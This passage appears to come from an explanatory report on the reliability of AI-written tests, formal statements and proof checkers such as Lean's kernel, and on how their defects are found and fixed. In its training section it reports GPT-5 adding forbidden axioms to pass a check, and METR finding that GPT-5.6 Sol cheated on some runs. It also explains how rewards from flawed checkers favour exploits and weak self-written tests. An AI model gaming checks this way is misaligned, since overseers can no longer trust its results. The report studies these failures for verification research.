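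Hamidi and colleagues ran suites of AI-written tests on AI-written programs with 6,066 hard-to-find faults. The suites triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. The models were much better at finding inputs that triggered faults than at predicting the correct results. The researchers then kept those inputs, hid the code and asked the models to work out the expected results from the description. Detection rose by around 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. The gain appeared only in suites chosen for their mutation score, which is odd because better expected results should help any suite that triggers a fault.

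Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, also kept the code hidden and found that the expected results agreed more closely with the written requirements than with the program. This is the right direction for a test to err in, provided the requirements are correct.

### Tests that get in the way of a fix

Some tests are supposed to be based on what the code does. A regression test records a program's current behavior so that later changes don't alter it by accident. If that behavior is already wrong, the test passes while the fault remains and fails when someone fixes it.

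Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 real pull requests to three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They used only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one SciPy example, the fault made an ordinary call produce an error, and the test passed only if that error occurred. A developer who later fixed the fault would see this test fail and might think the fix had broken something.

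The method partly accounts for how the two rates compare. Like ordinary test-writing tools, Claude revised each test to make it pass on the faulty code, so a test could reveal the fault only if these revisions failed. The situation is worse with ordinary tools, which would have discarded those tests, so a developer would never see the few that exposed the fault.

The researchers put the fault back into each later version of the project, which helps explain why between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests were still enforcing it at the end of the history they followed. The more useful result is that the developers' own later tests would have caught the fault in only 6% of cases in Qiskit, 8% in pandas and 36% in SciPy.

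Papadakis is a co-author of this study and of those by Konstantinou and Hamidi, and all three relied on smaller, cheaper models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups. *TestPrism* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and suggests that wrong expectations remain a problem. Two experts studied 286 failed attempts at writing tests and attributed half to faulty checks, 35% to missing inputs and 15% to errors in running the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at rejecting wrong programs than at accepting right ones, while Qwen3.8 Max had the opposite weakness.

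### A different model as reviewer

Asking a different model to write the tests or review the code might help, because it may not make the same mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* treats this as an open question, since a separate conversation with the same model still involves the same training data.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from mixing models. Replacing one Opus review with a review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than using Opus twice.

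This is weak evidence. Song worked alone, and the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete. More importantly, the errors were planted and didn't come from the author model's own misreadings, so Claude was not especially likely to overlook them. A second model could help more with real misreadings than it did here.

A second model could also share the first model's errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), not the group that studied formalization gaming. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so using two of the best models may reduce p more than it reduces c.

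Specifications show a similar pattern. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has AI models formalize the same request in two deliberately different languages, in the hope that mistakes in one won't recur in the other. The rate at which wrong specifications shared the same wrong meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of problems and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Changing the language helped, but most of the shared errors on the first set remained. Knight and Leveson had similarly described the independence as "syntactic only" in an earlier project where one person wrote specifications in three languages.

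AI-written tests work better when the model has a reliable source for the right answers. Yu and colleagues used AI-written tests to reject about a fifth of previously passing patches, and the models that wrote those tests could see the developers' own fixes. A company that asks an AI system for a new program has no such fix to give it.

### Training on whatever passes

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can use a test suite or a proof checker to give the scores. A wrong attempt that passes because of a defect in the checker earns the same reward as a correct one.

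A defect that lets wrong attempts pass distorts training more when the task is harder. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 attempts pass because of a defect. On an easy task where 500 of the 1,000 are correct, those 3 make up 0.6% of the rewarded attempts. On a hard task where only one is correct, they make up 75%, so training mostly strengthens the wrong behaviour. Exploiting a defect that works on many tasks also earns a reward on each of them, while a correct solution to one task may be useless for the next. The old bug in Lean's library search, which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used in several proofs, could have earned rewards across tasks in this way.

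This can happen without the model intending to cheat or the developers noticing. If the model writes the tests that determine its reward, training can also favour weaker tests, because they are easier to pass.

Older repair programs had the same problem, though they used no language model. They made many small changes to faulty code and kept those that passed the tests. Wu and colleagues report that for two such programs, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. In another case, researchers were repairing the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

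Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AI agents revised their patches using AI-written tests. It covered 449 tasks, and a separate evaluation, which the agents couldn't see, judged the patches that passed:

| Model | Stage | Passed the AI-written tests | Of these, failed the hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
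| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision did increase the number of good patches, those that passed both evaluations, from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But each model gained 22 passing patches overall, and most of that increase came from wrong patches, which rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. The models' weights didn't change in this experiment, so it shows the effect of repeated feedback from imperfect tests, not of training. Some of the hidden evaluation's results may also have been wrong.

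Using generated tests only to choose among finished patches avoids the feedback, but the tests can still reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, such a filter discarded four-fifths of the correct patches, and 47.8% of the patches it accepted were correct by the benchmark's standard.

Models sometimes break the rules to pass a check. GPT-5 did this in the formalization gaming experiment by adding forbidden axioms, though nobody showed that training on flawed checkers had caused it. Such behaviour also makes a model's ability harder to measure. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may underestimate its ability, because it might have completed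 some of the tasks honestly.

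## How wrong statements, tests and checkers get found and fixed

A faulty checker keeps accepting wrong answers, and people keep citing a misformalized theorem, until someone finds and fixes the error. This takes four steps: noticing that a result looks wrong, tracing the fault to the statement, test or checker, repairing it, and revising the results that relied on it.

### From suspicion to revision

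People notice an error only when something looks wrong. The Collatz "disproof" drew suspicion because it suddenly refuted a famous conjecture. A weak test in a coding task is easier to miss, because a wrong solution that gets through is counted as an ordinary pass.

When Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, either the conjecture was false, the Lean statement differed from it, or Lean was at fault. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a proof of `False`. Since `False` doesn't mention Collatz and isn't a translation of anything, the fault had to be in Lean. In the postmortem that skybrian quoted, Leonardo de Moura attributed the fault to the kernel's code, not the logic behind it.

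Whoever fixes an error has to know the correct version and have permission to make the change. Lean's logic determines what the kernel should reject, but no similar standard determines what Erdős meant by problem 124. He died before the easier wording appeared in print, so nobody could ask him about it.

To revise the results, people need a record of what depended on the faulty part. Lean stores complete proofs, so users can run old ones through the corrected kernel, and a proof that exploited the bug should fail. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, advised organizations that use Lean for security work to do this. But his notice also shows that news about fixes can be unreliable. On 2 August he wrote that no stable release contained the fix, although *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, announces one dated five days earlier. Brossard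 also complained that the Lean project had no private channel for reporting security flaws.

Benchmark scores are hard to revise after the tasks are corrected. Someone has to rerun every model, but papers often omit the benchmark version, and an old model may no longer be available. Correcting a faulty checker also doesn't undo the training of a prover that learned from its verdicts.

### How long known defects lasted

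The dates below are approximate, especially for the benchmarks, where different people found different errors over several years.

| Defect | Introduced | Found | Time before discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful statements in miniF2F | By 2022 | Gradually, with a full hand check in 2025 | Up to about 3 years | Over 300 statements corrected in 2025, with some defects left |
| Unfaithful statements in ProofNet | 2023 | By 2025 | Up to about 2 years | A corrected version, ProofNet#, with at least one defect left |
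| Easy wording of Erdős problem 124 | 1997 | November 2025 | 28 years | Thomas Bloom explained the two versions, but Erdős's intention remains uncertain |
| Missing check in Lean's kernel | By June 2024, probably by September 2023 | July 2026 | 2 to 3 years | An hour after the report |
| Unfair and weak tests in SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 2025 and early 2026 | Up to 18 months | None of the whole set; OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026 |
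| Unfair and weak tests in SWE-bench Pro | By late 2025 | By July 2026 | About 8 months or more | None of the whole set; OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 |

Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected, which would date the kernel bug back to at least the official release of Lean 4.0, in September 2023 according to Lean FRO's *About*. In June 2024, Breitner (2024) discussed the kernel's handling of the same kind of data type in *nested inductives in the kernel*, so that part of the kernel existed by then.

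Repairs can be incomplete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their programs on two hand-corrected versions of miniF2F and found eight proven defects in each, two more than in the current copy of an older repository. ProofNet went from five proven defects to one after people corrected it.

The kernel was fixed quickly because nobody could dispute a proof of `False`. Anyone could run it, see the contradiction and confirm that the corrected kernel rejected it. Identifying a flaw in a coding benchmark usually requires judgement. Five engineers and a team of AI agents reviewed the same SWE-bench Pro tasks and disagreed about dozens of them.

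Public attention also helped. Ramana Kumar's repository contained a claimed solution to a famous problem, and people examined it within three days. Few people outside the field read a ProofNet exercise on Sylow subgroups. The kernel also has a maintainer whose job is to fix it, whereas several groups keep their own copies of miniF2F, so a correction in one may never reach the others.

None of this made people look for the bug before July 2026. The bug had been there for at least two years and took an hour to fix, so more searching would have shortened its lifetime far more than faster repairs would have. AI models now do a lot of this searching.

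A good repair also makes the same mistake easier to catch next time. Lean FRO's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a page in the public Lean Kernel Arena, has a small file with the kind of malformed definition that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Every checker in the arena should reject the file, including checkers written later.

### What a prover's success reveals

An AI prover can expose bad statements while it works on them. Suppose a theorem has the form "if H, then C", where H stands for all its hypotheses and C for its conclusion. Each of the following results is a warning:

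| What the prover finds | What is probably wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that H contradicts itself | The statement is vacuous | The repeating word in CombiBench, for which Lean counted 0 as a period |
| A case in which H holds and C fails | The statement is false | The Olympiad problem about 997 points, if all the points coincide |
| A very short proof of C, or one that never uses H | The statement is too weak | The extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped |

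The first two results come with proofs that Lean can check, so nobody has to trust the AI system's opinion of the statement. The last is only a hint that the statement is wrong, because a correct theorem can also have a short proof or an unnecessary hypothesis.

Trying to prove the negation of a formal statement is worthwhile even when everyone believes the original theorem. If the prover succeeds, either the theorem is false or its translation is wrong, and for a textbook theorem a wrong translation is much more likely.

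Counterexample search can find some wrong statements without a strong prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite two older tools for the proof assistant Isabelle. Quickcheck tries random values, while Nitpick looks for a small finite setting in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails, using a program that solves large systems of true-or-false conditions. Such tools are harder to build for Lean because of its richer types. Ammanamanchi and colleagues still found 79 counterexamples across their 13 overlapping benchmark versions, 55 of them in the full FormalMath set.

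### What a failed attempt reveals

A failed proof attempt can be evidence too, but only if the prover is good. Let w be the share of statements that are wrong and unprovable, and s the share of correct statements that the prover can prove. After a failure, the chance that the statement is wrong is

w / [w + (1 − w)(1 − s)].

A failed proof attempt is stronger evidence that a statement is wrong when the prover is stronger. If 5% of the statements are wrong, a failure by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which proves 15% of the repaired benchmark statements, raises the chance that a statement is wrong only to about 6%. The chance rises to 34% for a prover with a 90% success rate, and to 84% for one with a 99% success rate. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it limited its audit of SWE-bench Verified to tasks that its o3 model often failed.

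People can no longer assume that a problem solved in an afternoon was easy or misstated. When Aristotle proved problem 124 within hours in November 2025, its speed was a reason to suspect the statement. Less than a year later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model behind them used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. People can still check for other warning signs, such as a proof that is two lines long or ignores a hypothesis.

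If a statement is true, takes real work to prove and uses all its hypotheses, proving it gives no sign that it isn't the intended one. Examples include the Olympiad inequality whose formal version dropped the question about equality, Erdős's misstated problem 75 and the IronFleet specification that left out repeated requests. People found these errors by comparing the statement with something outside it, such as the contest paper, Erdős's other articles or what a user of the server would expect.

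### Reviewed benchmarks and public registries

Expert review catches some of the errors that provers miss, and some newer projects are designed to reduce how much experts have to read. One is lean-eval, a benchmark and public leaderboard that Lean FRO launched in June 2026. According to Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, people review each proposed problem before it enters the benchmark, and comparator checks the solutions. Each problem should need mostly Mathlib's existing definitions to state, and preferably have a published solution in ordinary mathematics.

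The organizers also usually drop a problem if a single query to Aristotle solves it. They do this to keep the benchmark hard, but it should also remove many accidentally trivial statements. It won't remove false ones, because Aristotle can't prove them. Reviewers can help find those by comparing the assumptions in the published solution with those in the Lean version. These rules narrow the benchmark, largely excluding research whose definitions Mathlib lacks.

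Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs, opened in August 2026. In *Palomar* on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why people who don't know Lean struggle to judge a claimed proof. They need to check that the proof passes, that it adds no axioms or other cheats, and that the formal statement matches the announced result. The registry automates the first two checks and is meant to make the third manageable.

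Like comparator, the registry keeps the statement and the proof in separate files. Palomar's submission template limits the statement file to 1,000 lines and requires its definitions to be explained in ordinary language. The file can rely on Lean's core, Mathlib, CSLib and Tau Ceti, but the registry prominently flags any use of the last two because readers then have more to trust.

Submitters must also declare whether their theorem formalizes a published result, adapts one or proves one in a new way, and whether anyone has reviewed it. The template warns that the automatic checks do not establish "fidelity to a source", so a listing in Palomar does not imply expert approval. In February, *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) proposed an earlier project that invited experts to sign off on each statement. The project listed two collections of proofs at the time.

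In Tau Ceti, people step in at an earlier stage, setting and reviewing the plans for what the library should contain. AI systems write all the Lean, which is subject to adversarial review. According to Lean FRO's history of the project, AI does that review too. This saves a great deal of human reading, but an AI reviewer may share the author's misunderstanding, so the definitions may fail to carry out even a good plan.

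### Testing a definition before using it

Proving a few facts about a definition is often a better way to check it than reading it. Lean FRO's list of lean-eval problems includes the Baer–Suzuki theorem, for which the submitter had to add a definition of the p-core of a finite group, its largest normal subgroup whose size is a power of the prime p. The theorem says that an element x belongs to the p-core exactly when, for every conjugate g⁻¹xg, x and that conjugate generate a group whose size is a power of p.

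Imagine that someone defined the p-core as the set of all x with this property. The theorem would then be true by definition, and a prover could finish it in one line. Three test lemmas would protect against this and most other mistakes:

1. The p-core is a normal subgroup.
2. Its size is a power of p.
3. It contains every other normal subgroup whose size is a power of p.

Only one subgroup has all three properties. Anyone who used the circular definition would have to prove most of the Baer–Suzuki theorem to establish the first two, so it would save no work. Small cases can also expose a wrong definition. In the group of six permutations of three objects, the 3-core has three elements and the 2-core has one, so a definition that gives other sizes is wrong.

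Sutherland used a similar test when he derived known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis from its Lean version. Such tests require extra proof work for each new definition, though AI provers have reduced the effort. Someone still has to choose lemmas that rule out the likely mistakes, and a lemma can be misstated too.

### Release standards for benchmarks

In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues proposed standards for anyone who publishes a set of Lean problems. Most of them cost almost nothing:

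- State problems with Lean's `proof_wanted` command instead of leaving `sorry` where the proof should go.
- Turn off the feature that converts undeclared names into variables.
- Run automatic checks for division by zero, subtraction of natural numbers and similar traps.
- Never state a problem as an axiom.
- Record the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the problems were written for.
- Check that each statement includes every requirement of the original problem.

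Later code can cite a statement left with `sorry` as if it had been proved. `proof_wanted` checks that a statement is well formed but doesn't let later code cite it. The difference matters most when an evaluation doesn't check which axioms a proof depends on. Palomar and comparator deliberately use `sorry` in the statement file, but comparator rejects any solution whose proof depends on it.

A rule against axioms would have prevented the 199 axioms in ProverBench, and turning off automatic variables would catch the `pi` that means an arbitrary number. Only the final recommendation deals with meaning in general, and it takes the most work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest using AI to decide which problems people should read first. In their own test, GPT-5.2 cost $6.86 to answer 552 questions about 92 problems, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. If an expert needs 15 minutes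 to judge a warning, which is how long a review took for CLEVER's specifications, finding each real error takes about an hour of human work.

### How much people can review

Checking a proof used to take more time than people had. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that it was 99% sure the proof was correct. In January 2003, Hales started a project to check the proof by machine, and it finished in August 2014. AI agents took 11 days to do the same for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

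People have not become similarly faster at reading statements. Fewer than a quarter of Lee and colleagues' algebra exercises have passed their two-person review, and the Aletheia team did not translate its answers into Lean because checking the statements would have taken too much effort.

AI systems now produce far larger libraries. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company AxiomMath turned about 7,654 pages of an online algebraic geometry reference into some 16 million lines of Lean. The kernel checks the proofs, but people still need to check that the definitions and theorem statements match the original pages. Mismatches are a real risk, as the errors in Meta's translated textbooks show, and they can affect later results that build on them. An expert who could check a page in 15 minutes would need about 1,900 hours,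 roughly a year of full-time work, and a second reader would double that.

Even many reviewers can miss serious flaws. The developers who screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified wrote about 5,100 reviews, about 55 per developer, and still missed serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI released. Reviewers often have to work through a solution, not just read the test, to find a hidden requirement.

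Another difficulty with software is that few people who know what a program should do can read a formal specification. TiCoder avoids this by asking users about particular inputs and outputs, though each question takes some of their time.

### Whether proofs spare people the reading

De Moura, who created Lean, has argued that proofs can make AI-written software trustworthy. On a slide from one of his 2026 talks, he asks, "When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?" His example is lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and proved. In his slides for a March talk, *Lean* (2026), he summarizes the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

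The slides that de Moura used in May print the theorem itself, and it includes this hypothesis:

`(hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)`

The one-gigabyte limit makes "every possible input" an overstatement. De Moura could fairly reply that a reader can find the limit in one line without examining the program or its proof, though his critics could fairly answer that someone still had to read that line. The missing guarantee for files from strangers is harder to spot, because a reader has to know how people use compression software.

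Critics of the optimistic view think the burden moves from proofs to statements. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) cites a test on 178 research-level examples in which the best agent wrote Lean that compiled for 61.8% of the statements, but only 11.2% had the right meaning. It also cites an expert review of Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which found that Claude was good at repairing proofs but poor at writing definitions and connecting parts of the library.

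Translation is improving. Jana and colleagues added a specialized agent to Claude Code and raised its share of semantically correct theorems from 41.9% to 79.8% on their own benchmark. A theorem counts as correct if any of four attempts succeeds. Even with the agent, all four attempts failed on about a fifth of the theorems. For the rest, a mathematician without an answer key would still have to work out which attempts were right.

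Both sides accept that a kernel saves people from reading proofs. De Moura doesn't claim that kernels are safe from attack, either. Brossard quotes him as saying of the Collatz episode, "This is going to keep happening." Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Having different versions protects against accidental errors, but the Collatz disproof showed that it doesn't rule out a deliberate exploit.

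How much people still have to read depends on the size of the statement compared with what the kernel checks. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to vet one line and the definitions behind it, while the kernel checked more than 17 million lines. De Moura's case is very strong there, but it is weaker for the Stacks Project, where the statements alone would take a year to read, and for most business software, where nobody has written the statement at all. Mathematicians had also studied the Riemann hypothesis for years before anyone needed the Lean version, whereas a shop manager who asks for last month's sales has no community of experts to vet the definition of "month".
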